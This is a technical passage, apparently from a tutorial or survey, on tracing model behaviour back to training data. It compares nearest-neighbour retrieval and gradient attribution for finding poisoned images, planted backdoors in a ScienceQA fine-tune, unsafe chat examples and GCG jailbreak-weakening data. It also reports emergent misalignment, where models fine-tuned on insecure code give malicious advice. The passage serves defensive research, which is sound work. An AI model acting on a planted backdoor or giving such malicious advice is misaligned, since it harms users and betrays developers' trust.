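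$$\text{sim}(q,z)=\frac{h_q\cdot h_z}{\lVert h_q\rVert\,\lVert h_z\rVert}$$

The investigator sorts the photographs by their cosine similarity to the query and looks at the top k. Dividing each vector by its length before saving it makes later searches faster, because the cosine is then just a dot product. Without this division, a dot product can rank a photograph with an unusually long vector highly for queries it barely resembles. Euclidean distance gives the same ranking as the cosine once the vectors have unit length, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product.

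The choice of k depends mostly on how many examples somebody has time to inspect, but a small k limits recall.

A language model computes a vector for every token, so the investigator also has to reduce each text to a single vector. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, define two common ways to do this: take the last token's vector, or average the vectors of all the tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, an early token's vector contains nothing about the text that follows, so a plain average gives a lot of weight to vectors computed from only part of the text. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, use a weighted average in which later tokens count for more:

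$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i\,h_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Ivison and colleagues tested these options by using them to choose training data. For each of seven benchmarks, they retrieved 10,000 examples similar to a few sample questions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them. The average benchmark score was 46.4 with the weighted average, 45.8 with the plain average, 45.4 with the last token alone and about 42 with randomly chosen examples. This is only weak evidence about tracing, because an example can improve a benchmark score without having caused any particular output.

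The same test gave 43.2 when the vectors covered only the user's prompt and 45.1 when they covered only the response. For tracing, there is a stronger reason to include the response, because the response contains what the example taught the model to say.

### Choosing a layer and correcting the vectors

Early layers of an image classifier mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, and later layers increasingly reflect the model's prediction. The neighbours of the truck photograph in an early layer are therefore likely to be other trucks. Near the output, they are more likely to be photographs that the model classifies as birds, including the planted ones.

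The last layer's vectors are the usual choice for text, but they tend to share large components in the same few directions, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the dataset's average vector is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Whitening corrects the spread of the vectors as well, as it does for gradients. With h̄ as the mean vector, and the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix in U and Λ, it replaces each vector h (written as a row) with

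$$\tilde h=(h-\bar h)\,U\,\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

and usually keeps only the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, chose 70,000 examples from a pool of 2 million to fine-tune a 16-billion-parameter model. Retrieval with uncorrected last-layer vectors gave an average benchmark score of 82.60, hardly better than the 82.58 from random selection. Whitening raised it to 83.96. Joining compressed vectors from the last 18 layers of a different encoder gave 83.26. The gaps are small, and this too is a test of data selection, but whitening is cheap enough for an investigator to try both versions. In a separate test, Shu and colleagues got the best results by keeping 768 of 4,096 coordinates.

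The choice of model seems to matter little for data selection. Shu and colleagues found almost no difference between four language models as encoders, and Ivison and colleagues could select good data for one model using the representations of another. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the texts themselves rather than from what a particular model has learned. To trace a backdoor, however, an investigator should use the model that misbehaved, because a model that never learned the trigger probably won't represent it as important.

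### What retrieval costs

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and computing a gradient takes about six. Ivison and colleagues needed 87 H100 GPU-hours to index 4.8 million examples. They did not have enough compute to run LESS, a gradient method that uses three checkpoints, on their pool of 5.8 million.

The measured gap can be larger than these estimates suggest. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model to search 10,000 chat examples for toxic ones. Comparing representations took 230 seconds, comparing plain gradients took 1,373 and LESS took 4,801.

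Representations also need less storage than most gradient indexes. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so indexing the examples TrackStar searched would take 3 terabytes instead of 48.

With 10,000 photographs, the investigator can compare the query with every vector in a fraction of a second. Larger collections usually need an approximate index, which groups similar vectors and searches only the most promising groups, at the risk of missing some true neighbours. *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an 810-gigabyte index of text embeddings for the Pile, a large collection of training text. Using 180 servers, a query took 1.35 seconds on average. A developer can also plan for retrieval from the start, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by indexing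 the training data of their model Steerling-8B.

Similarity scores are hard to compare across datasets and queries. As the Pile index grew, the average distance to the nearest neighbour kept falling, so a similarity of 0.9 is less remarkable in a large dataset than in a small one. Ivison and colleagues found that mathematics questions had closer neighbours than general chat requests. When they averaged the scores for several tasks, the tasks with high similarities dominated the selection. Selecting the best remaining example for each task in turn worked better, and an investigator with several bad outputs could do the same for each output.

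### Word matching and separate encoders

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, compares texts by the words they share. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches in long texts count for less. It needs no access to the model and can be very effective when a trigger is an unusual phrase that appears word for word in the poisoned examples. But it cannot match a paraphrase, and it has no direct equivalent for photographs.

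BM25 also tends to match boilerplate. When Schoenegger and Roth inspected its nearest neighbours in instruction-tuning data, they often found texts that shared a repeated instruction or a template that assigns the model a persona. Methods based on gradients, internal activations or separate encoders more often grouped examples by the behaviour they taught. For instance, they put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, though the topics were unrelated.

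A separate encoder is a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It recognises paraphrases and works when the investigator has the training data but no access to the model's activations. However, it gives the same neighbours whether or not the model under investigation learned the backdoor.

Retrieval results can also depend heavily on which text is encoded. In tests in *DataDignity* (2026), a small encoder given both the question and the answer ranked the right source first for 45.2% of plain queries but only 7.2% of obfuscated ones. Given the answer alone, the same encoder ranked it first for 6.6% of plain queries and 45.6% of obfuscated ones. Neither input got above 3.3% on indirect queries. An investigator who doesn't know how the attacker disguised the request may therefore want to run the search both ways, with and without the question.

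### How representations and gradients are related

In a classifier's last layer, the dot product of two gradients contains the similarity of the representations as one of its factors. The layer multiplies the representation h by a weight matrix W to get a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p. Let y be the vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is the prediction error e = p − y, so by the chain rule

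$$\nabla_W\,\ell=e\,h^{\top}$$

The earlier dot-product formula for a linear layer then reduces to a single term:

$$\nabla_W\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_W\ell(q)=(e_z\cdot e_q)\,(h_z\cdot h_q)$$

kNN retrieval with unit-length vectors uses only the second factor. Grad-Dot, applied to this layer, uses both.

The difference matters most for examples the model has already learned well. Suppose a simpler classifier only decides between "bird" and "not bird", so that each error is a single number. One of the planted trucks has a similarity of 0.95 to the query, and the model gives its false label, "bird", a probability of 0.99, so the size of its error is 0.01. A correctly labelled photograph of a heron in fog has a similarity of only 0.30, but the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.10, so the size of its error is 0.90.

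| Example | Similarity | Size of error | Dot product, before multiplying by the query's error | Cosine of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted truck | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| Heron in fog | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The query's error multiplies both scores equally, so it does not affect the ranking. The dot product ranks the heron first by a factor of 28 because the model's error on that photograph is still large. kNN retrieval and the cosine similarity of the gradients both rank the planted truck first. The cosine does so because dividing each gradient by its length removes the effect of the error's size.

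With more than two classes, the errors are vectors and normalising does not cancel them completely:

$$\cos(\nabla_W\ell(z),\nabla_W\ell(q))=\cos(e_z,e_q)\,\cos(h_z,h_q)$$

The extra factor lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative when the two examples push the model's answers in opposite directions. Contributor 5's delivery truck, which has a white sticker and a correct label, is an example. Suppose its similarity to the query is 0.97 and the classes are "bird", "truck" and everything else. The model gives the query probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, so its error with the label "bird" is (−0.05, 0.04, 0.01). It gives the delivery truck probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so the error with the label "truck" is (0.2, −0.2, 0). The cosine of these errors is the extra factor, −0.98, and multiplying it by the similarity gives a gradient cosine of −0.95. kNN retrieval ranks the delivery truck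 above the planted one, while the negative gradient cosine correctly counts it as evidence against the answer "bird".

The identity covers only one layer. A full gradient score sums similar products over every layer, each using that layer's inputs and backpropagated errors. In a language model, each product is also a sum over pairs of tokens, which a single averaged vector cannot reproduce. Rankings by gradient score and by representation similarity can therefore differ widely in practice. Schoenegger and Roth compared them on seven fine-tuned language models and five datasets and found almost no rank correlation between gradient scores and similarities from separate encoders.

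### What kNN retrieval ignores

An image classifier's representation comes from the pixels alone, so kNN retrieval gives a photograph the same score whether or not its label is correct. A simple remedy is to keep only neighbours whose label matches the bad output. In the running case, this would remove contributor 5's trucks and keep the planted ones. For a language model, the representation includes the label if the vector covers the response as well as the prompt, though a long prompt can still dominate the vector.

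kNN retrieval also ignores whether an example changed the model at all. The investigator could photograph another truck with a white square, run it through the classifier and get a very high similarity, although the model never trained on that photograph. Similarity shows only that the model now treats two inputs alike. A near neighbour in the training data may have taught it to do so, or the model may have learned this from other examples and applied it to both.

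*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) tested several similarity measures, partly by checking whether the most similar training example belonged to the query's class or subclass. The cosine of gradients did best overall. It has an advantage over plain representations on these class tests because it takes the label into account.

### Deep k-NN: filtering without a query

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) also uses nearest neighbours in representation space, but to filter a dataset before training. The defence removes every training example whose label is not the most common one among its neighbours. It does not need a bad output to start from, and it does not link examples to particular mistakes.

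They designed it for clean-label attacks such as feature collision. The attacker alters a photograph of a frog until its representation is close to that of one chosen airplane. Training on the altered photograph moves the boundary between the classes so that the model classifies the airplane as a frog. But the altered frog lies among airplanes in representation space, so its label differs from those of its neighbours.

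The defence fails if k is too small, because most of a poisoned example's neighbours can then be other poisoned examples with the same label. Suppose the attacker plants n altered frogs. Each has at most n − 1 other altered frogs among its k neighbours, so at least k − (n − 1) of the neighbours are airplanes. Airplanes are certain to win the vote when k exceeds 2(n − 1), and Peri and colleagues use the slightly stricter rule that k should exceed 2n. With 20 altered frogs and a k of 10, all 10 neighbours could be altered frogs. If k is 41, at least 22 neighbours are airplanes and at most 19 are frogs.

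An operator does not know n in advance, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of examples in the largest class. If the 10,000 photographs in the running case fell into ten equal classes, k would be 1,000 to 2,000, far more than anyone would inspect by hand after a retrieval. If k is much larger than an example's own class, neighbours from other classes can outvote clean examples too. In their tests, accuracy fell slightly when k passed twice the class size and sharply beyond four times. Small classes also need protection, and the operator can copy their examples until all classes are the same size.

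With suitable values of k, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisoned images in a feature collision attack, along with 0.6% of the clean images. In a stronger attack that surrounds the target with poisoned images, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. The setting was favourable because the model that computed the representations had trained on clean data before the poisoned images arrived. The classifier in the running case has already learned that a white square means "bird". Its last layer may place the planted trucks among real birds, which have the same label, and Deep k-NN would then keep them. Retrieval can still find them because the query also has a white square.

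Later defences check for other irregularities among neighbours. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) studied an attack that blends real examples of one class and gives the results another label. The poisoned examples form a tight cluster inside the wrong class. One defence in the paper flags examples whose neighbours are unusually close, and another flags examples whose neighbours' majority label changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size. The first identified every poisoned image without a false alarm on two image datasets, but it relies on the tight clustering characteristic of this attack. It might also flag nearly identical photographs uploaded by an honest contributor.

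### Training an encoder to predict influence

Two recent methods keep the cheap search but train a small encoder so that similar vectors indicate influence. Both work on text.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AirRep, which learns from the results of actual training runs. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a half-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded each model's loss on held-out queries. They then trained a 30-million-parameter encoder to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a query. The team excluded pairs with nearly equal losses, since random variation between runs could explain the difference.

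AirRep scores a whole group of examples, S, at once. With h now standing for the encoder's vectors, the score is

$$f(q,S)=h_q\cdot\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,h_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|h_q\cdot h_i|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp|h_q\cdot h_j|}$$

The weights α give most of the influence to the few examples relevant to the query. Suppose a contributor's 1,000 texts include 20 poisoned ones, each with a dot product of 5 with the query, while the other 980 have a dot product of 0. The plain average is 0.1, but the weighted score is about 3.8. Doubling the number of poisoned texts to 40 raises the weighted score only to 4.3. A sum of individual scores would double, even though extra copies of the same poison often have little further effect.

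Training the encoder raised its average linear datamodeling score on four datasets from 0.08 to 0.20, and adding the weights raised it to 0.26, compared with 0.18 for LoGRA. Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast as LoGRA. However, the training runs take so much GPU time that, even with a smaller training set for the encoder, AirRep saved GPU time overall only when there were more than about 475,000 examples to score.

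AirRep may be less suited to finding planted behaviour than these averages suggest. Sun and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked example matched the query in being safe or unsafe. It did 90.6% of the time with the original encoder and 87.2% with AirRep. They suspect AirRep did worse because its training data lacked harmful content. Ordinary fine-tuning data also contains no backdoors, so the encoder could not have learned from it how a trigger affects a model.

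Influcoder learns from gradients instead. Kachler and colleagues add small trainable matrices called LoRA adapters to the target model and compute gradients only for these adapters, using the response part of each example. They calculate the cosine between the gradients of sampled training examples and queries, then train an encoder to reproduce the resulting rankings. Because the rankings are based on cosines, examples with large errors do not dominate them the way the heron example dominated the dot product.

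Influcoder, using an encoder of 68 million parameters, scored training examples 35 times as fast as LoGRA did on the 4-billion-parameter target model and 18 times as fast as LoGRA did on a 1.7-billion-parameter stand-in. Including setup, Influcoder used less total compute than LESS on the stand-in after scoring about 7,100 examples, and less than LoGRA after about 25,000.

The encoder can only be as good as the gradient scores it approximates, and these leave out the Hessian. Its accuracy also drops considerably on kinds of data that were not in its training set. This is a serious limitation for an investigator, because the poisoned examples may be unlike anything in that set. Kachler and colleagues recommend computing gradients directly when the data could come from any source.

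## Which method finds the right examples: tests with known answers

Gradient scores and kNN retrieval usually differ in which examples they pick out, so an investigator can't simply use whichever takes less compute. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models, scoring 1,000 documents for each, and found that methods agree mainly with others of the same kind. In one test, they drew random pairs of training examples and used one method's scores to predict which example another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were generally right more than 75% of the time for two gradient methods or two separate encoders, but at most 65% of the time for a gradient method and a method based on representations.

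The methods' top results also overlap only partly. For each pair of methods, Schoenegger and Roth looked for the training example on which the two methods' five nearest neighbours overlapped most. Even on that example, plain gradients and last-token representations shared only three of five neighbours in a fact-tracing dataset and two of five in a set of mathematics problems.

Researchers can save compute by making a shortlist with kNN retrieval and calculating gradients only for the examples on it. But the two methods agree so little that the shortlist may leave out the examples the gradients would have ranked first. Schoenegger and Roth recommend making the shortlist with a gradient-based method that takes less compute. However, they measured agreement, not accuracy, and two methods can agree on the wrong examples. To find out which method is right, researchers need training data in which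 they already know which examples caused the behaviour.

### Choosing data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts

Jiao and colleagues tested gradient methods, representation similarity and BM25 on several tasks. One task was choosing training data, which again is only weak evidence about tracing. Each method picked 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to match a few sample questions from a benchmark, and the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection.

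On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 62.4 with examples chosen by the position-weighted average of representations, 61.2 with the last token's representation, 60.0 with LESS and 58.4 with the cosine of gradients. Three random selections scored between 59.4 and 60.9, so the gradient methods did no better than chance. On grade-school mathematics problems, no method clearly beat random selection. In a similar test on pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model, BM25, representations and gradients all averaged between 47.5 and 47.6, against 46.7 for random data, but selecting by gradients took eleven times as much computation as selecting at random.

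The search for unsafe chat examples does have a known answer, because the team hid those examples among harmless ones in the earlier test. The table gives the AUPRC, first without decoys and then with them.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |
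| Cosine of gradients | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 / 0.313 | 0.609 / 0.334 | not run |

Representation similarity performed best on both Llama models, and LESS performed best on Pythia by a narrow margin. Among the gradient methods, normalising mattered more than correcting for curvature. LESS and plain gradient cosine similarity both divide each gradient by its length, and both outperformed EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian far better but uses an unnormalised dot product.

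This test favours methods that detect resemblance, because the queries were held-out examples from the same three datasets that supplied the planted ones. A method can therefore find many of the planted examples by recognising a dataset's style. When the examples responsible are openly unsafe, an investigator may not need attribution at all. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, judged each example on its text alone and scored 0.827 without decoys and 0.817 with them. With the decoys in place, it beat every tracing method. But it would miss mislabelled examples whose content is harmless, such as a photograph of a truck labelled "bird".

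Earlier fact-tracing tests favoured word matching because the right sources used the same words as the query. To remove this advantage, Jiao and colleagues altered the sources, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the training data taught a consistent but false fact. They measured recall at 50.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
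| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

Here the cosine of gradients beat representation similarity by 0.117 on Pythia, by 0.032 on the small Llama model and by 0.001 on the large one. Three models from two families are weak evidence of a trend, but the results suggest that the extra computation for gradients helps less when a model's representations are good.

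Which method does best also depends on the measure. On the large Llama model, LESS had the highest mean reciprocal rank of any method, 0.991, so it nearly always put a true source first. But its recall was well below that of representation similarity. LESS might therefore suit an investigator who needs one convincing example, but it would not suit one who wants to remove every source.

### Grammar and facts learned in pretraining

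A model may not have learned from the examples labelled as the right answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of models, one on the full training data and one on the same data without any of the sentences that had a certain property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each query, the team scored 5 million sentences with BM25 and three gradient methods (the cosine of gradients, TrackStar and K-FAC), but they did not test representation similarity.

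Each query had a counterpart that differed only in the property under study, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting a training sentence's score for the wrong version from its score for the right one removes much of the effect of shared content, such as boys and injuries.

With the largest models, the results depended heavily on what the team was tracing:

- For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top 10 results had the right construction.
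- For word order in questions, and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, the best precision at 10 was about 51%.
- For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", no gradient method got above 30%, while BM25 scored 100%.
- For facts, the best result was 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

K-FAC was the best gradient method on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was the best on facts, and the plain cosine was the weakest throughout. BM25 matched the best gradient method on question word order and was worse on everything else except reflexives, where its perfect score probably comes from how the test was built. The two versions of the query differ only in the word "himself", so the subtraction turns BM25 into a search for that word, and most sentences that contain it have the right construction.

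Despite the low scores for gradients, many of the sentences counted as misses were closely related to the target. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it teaches the model to match a pronoun to "boy".

Facts are even harder to trace to particular sentences. The model trained on Wikipedia knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported well. The team then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model on the remaining text. The new model failed on only 261 of the facts that the first one knew, and still knew the other 400 or so.

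Among K-FAC's top 10 results for the 261 remaining facts, 19% were sentences with both names and 66% were sentences with just one. Some of the one-name results may be correct attributions, since a model that reads about one country very often will also guess it more often. But 22% of the results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text, although this normalisation helped in the search for unsafe examples.

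They trained only one model for each amount of data, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also found that subtracting the score for the wrong version was essential for reflexives and for words such as "anymore", but that for the other patterns the correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking. An investigator does not usually have a matching pair of queries, but in the running case one is easy to make by keeping the same photograph and changing the label from "bird" to "truck".

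### A backdoor with harmless lookalikes

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* includes the test closest to the running case, a direct comparison of gradients with representations. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions with an explanation before each answer. Of these, 4,000 were clean, 500 were poisoned, and 500 contained the trigger but were harmless.

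Each prompt began with the label "Review Set" or "Practice Set", and some ended with a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. The backdoor required both the "Review Set" label and the note, and only prompts with both had responses that gave a wrong answer. "Practice Set" prompts with the same note had correct answers, and these harmless examples have the same role as contributor 5's delivery trucks. The poisoned responses kept the original, correct explanation and changed only the letter of the answer at the end.

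After training, the backdoor worked on 81% of triggered questions in Qwen3-8B, 83% in Gemma-2-9B and 49% in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then ranked all 5,000 training examples, using triggered questions with the wrong answer as queries.

A gradient score is computed by differentiating some number, and they tried several. The response loss is the average loss over every token of the response, and the explanation loss covers only the explanation. The answer logit is the model's raw score for the answer's letter before the softmax. The answer margin is the chosen letter's logit minus the highest logit among the other letters. The table shows AUPRC, with the spread over three training runs.

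| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.492 ± 0.283 | 0.258 ± 0.235 | 0.626 ± 0.243 |
| Final-model gradients, response loss | 0.092 ± 0.007 | 0.095 ± 0.004 | 0.121 ± 0.014 |
| Final-model gradients, answer logit | 0.221 ± 0.027 | 0.260 ± 0.039 | 0.448 ± 0.075 |
| TracIn, response loss | 0.481 ± 0.223 | 0.246 ± 0.110 | 0.115 ± 0.006 |
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 ± 0.028 | 0.855 ± 0.059 | 0.464 ± 0.029 |
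| Random ranking | 0.105 ± 0.006 | 0.105 ± 0.006 | 0.105 ± 0.006 |

With the response loss, the default, gradients from the final model did no better than random on Qwen and Gemma and hardly better on Llama. Switching to the answer logit at least doubled the score on all three models. On Gemma, the answer margin scored slightly higher than the answer logit, at 0.296. TRAK and LESS improved in the same way.

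The best method also varied by model. TracIn with the answer logit was far ahead on Qwen and Gemma, while representation similarity had the highest average on Llama, the model that had learned the backdoor least well. But the results for representation similarity varied widely between training runs, and on Gemma the spread was almost as large as the average. An investigator with one trained model therefore can't tell whether representation similarity works well on it.

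Representation similarity also retrieved harmless examples by mistake. On Qwen, its top 500 results included 21% of them, twice as many as a random choice would. TracIn with the answer logit included only 0.1%, and retraining without its top 500 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate from 81% to 5%. On Llama, however, TracIn retrieved 19% of the harmless examples.

### Why the measured behaviour decides the result

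The response loss does badly because it averages over the whole response, and only the answer letter is wrong. If the explanation and answer take up 50 tokens, the wrong letter gets only 2% of the weight. The other 98% measures how well the model writes a correct explanation, and clean examples on the same topic help with that more than poisoned examples on other topics do.

Suppose the query's gradient for the whole response is (5, 1), where the first number comes from the explanation and the second from the answer. A clean example on the same topic has a gradient of (5, −1), because it teaches the same explanation but the opposite answer. A poisoned example on another topic has a gradient of (1, 1). Their dot products with the query's gradient are 24 and 6, so the clean example ranks first. If the investigator measures only the answer, the query's gradient becomes (0, 1). The dot products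 are then −1 and 1, and the poisoned example ranks first.

The softmax adds to the problem. A model that has learned a backdoor well gives the wrong letter a probability close to 1, so the prediction error on that token is close to zero and the token hardly affects the gradient of the loss. The logit's gradient does not contain this error, so it does not shrink as the probability approaches 1.

For an image classifier, the answer margin needs no extra machinery. If s is the score that the model gives to each class before the softmax, then for the truck photograph

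$$\ell(\text{truck})-\ell(\text{bird})=\log p_{\text{bird}}-\log p_{\text{truck}}=s_{\text{bird}}-s_{\text{truck}}$$

The gradient of this difference shows which parameter changes would favour "bird" over "truck". The investigator can use it in place of the query's loss gradient to narrow the question from "why bird?" to "why bird rather than truck?", much as the paired sentences do in the grammar tests.

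No single measure suits every fault, though. In another version of the ScienceQA test, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* mixed two kinds of faulty examples. Some had a wrong answer, and others had the right answer but an explanation copied from another question, on a similar topic where possible. On Qwen, the AUPRC for finding the wrong answers was 0.64 to 0.94 with the answer logit and margin, but 0.11 to 0.13 with the explanation loss. The explanation loss was better for finding the wrong explanations, where final-model gradients scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin. So an investigator has to decide which part of an output is wrong before computing any gradients.

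The query must also reproduce the fault exactly. For TracIn with the answer logit on Qwen, AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.308 when the researchers removed the trigger from the query, and to 0.061 when they kept the trigger but asked about the correct answer. Representation similarity fell from 0.492 to 0.075 without the trigger. The search could therefore fail with either method if a user crops the trigger out of the photograph before submitting it with a complaint.

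Representation similarity is weak largely because it leaves out what the model learned from each example, which is the error factor in the earlier formula for the last layer. In the search for wrong answers on Qwen, adding information about both the training example's error and the query's measured behaviour raised its AUPRC from 0.100 to as much as 0.984, so the representations themselves were good enough. Adding only one of the two did not help in the middle layers.

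A test on images gave similar results. A classifier was trained on 45,000 small photographs, 20% of them with random wrong labels, and the task was to find the wrong labels by their effect on predictions for a separate clean set. Random ranking scored 0.198 and representation similarity 0.216. TracIn scored 0.349 with the loss and 0.602 with the logit of the correct class. Influence functions, however, scored lower with the logit (0.421) than with the loss (0.535), and highest with the margin (0.587).

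Random labelling errors are particularly hard for kNN retrieval because the mislabelled photographs have nothing visible in common, unlike the planted trucks, cars and ships in the running case, which share a white square.

### Links that surface content hides

Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by giving malicious advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples contain only code and the bad outputs contain none, so there is little similarity in wording or topic for a search to match.

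Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could link harmful answers to insecure code. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code, 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. For each model, they collected harmful answers to ordinary questions and used SimpleLoRIF to score every code example by its average similarity to those answers. The AUC for ranking insecure code above secure code was 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

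The Mistral result is more convincing than the Qwen result. Before the fine-tuning on insecure code, the Mistral model scored 0.431, slightly worse than chance, so the link appeared only after it. The Qwen model scored 0.552 before the fine-tuning, and a smaller Qwen model with no such fine-tuning scored 0.590. Most of the 0.604 may therefore reflect a property of the code examples that Qwen models respond to even without the fine-tuning.

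The signal also depends on which model computes the gradients. When Mistral computed them, queries built from Qwen's harmful answers worked almost as well as those built from Mistral's own (AUC 0.832). When Qwen computed them for Mistral's answers, the AUC was 0.247. An AUC that low means the secure code usually ranks above the insecure code, so an investigator would accuse the wrong contributors.

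Reddy and colleagues did not run kNN retrieval on the same data. Their experiment shows that gradients can find a link between texts on unrelated topics, but not that kNN retrieval would fail to find it. A model that has become broadly malicious might well represent insecure code and malicious advice in similar ways.

The team then looked for examples that weaken a model's safety without appearing harmful. They compared the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, with 43,469 unsafe responses. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses, and called the rest SafeTulu. Nobody knows which examples in Tulu 3 weaken safety, so the team tested whether models trained on SafeTulu were harder to attack. The attack, GCG, adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string to try to make the model comply.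 The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Training data | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| LLM judge removes 20% | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Earlier gradient filter removes 20% | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

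SafeTulu did best on all four models, and scores on tests of general ability stayed about the same. It also did best against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, though by smaller margins. The judge was a language model that graded each example on how unsafe its content was, so it was unlikely to catch examples that look harmless.

Removing 20% of the data may not be the fairest setting for the judge. On the small Llama model, the judge did best when it removed 10%, but the resulting success rate of 35.0% was still worse than SafeTulu's 30.3%. The benefit disappeared when either filter removed 40%. Gradient similarity evidently identifies some harmful data, but a high score doesn't prove that a particular example did damage.

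The competing filters here were an LLM judge and an earlier gradient method, with no nearest-neighbour method. SafeTulu is therefore evidence that gradients work better than an LLM judge reading the content, but not that they work better than comparing representations.

### Training a retriever on known sources

*DataDignity*, which focuses on retrieval, generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about fictional people, places and things, and continued training nine language models on them. Since the facts appear nowhere else, any correct answer about them must come from these articles. Each article also had paraphrases, which counted as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which kept the subject and much of the wording but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the questions.

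The researchers tested 11 standard retrieval methods, including word matching and several encoders. They then trained a small network, ScoringModel, to give a response and its true source similar vectors. Its inputs were the language model's internal activations and ordinary text embeddings. During training, it had to pick out the true source from among unrelated articles, close neighbours and anti-documents. They trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

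ScoringModel found a correct source in its top 10 for 52.2% of responses, compared with 37.3% for the best standard method, averaged over nine models and five ways of phrasing the questions. On questions that the researchers disguised, for example with role play or irrelevant text, ScoringModel's average lead was 13.2 percentage points overall and 26.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

A simpler method, SteerFuse, needs no such training. It compares the output vectors for the response's tokens with the average activations for each article, then combines the result with an ordinary encoder's score. SteerFuse reached 42.3%, so the model's activations contain some information about sources that the encoder misses.

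Learning to reject lookalikes is a sensible way to handle the decoys that made plain similarity fail in the search for unsafe examples. But ScoringModel was trained on responses whose sources were already known, and on the same style of article as in the test. An operator could get such data by planting fictional documents before training, but an investigator who arrives afterwards usually cannot. The benchmark also counts a source as correct if it states the answer, whether or not removing it would change the output. The researchers tested no gradient methods.

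The table below shows the results of these tests. The measures differ between rows, so the sizes of the margins cannot be compared across rows.

| Task | Better method | Margin | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
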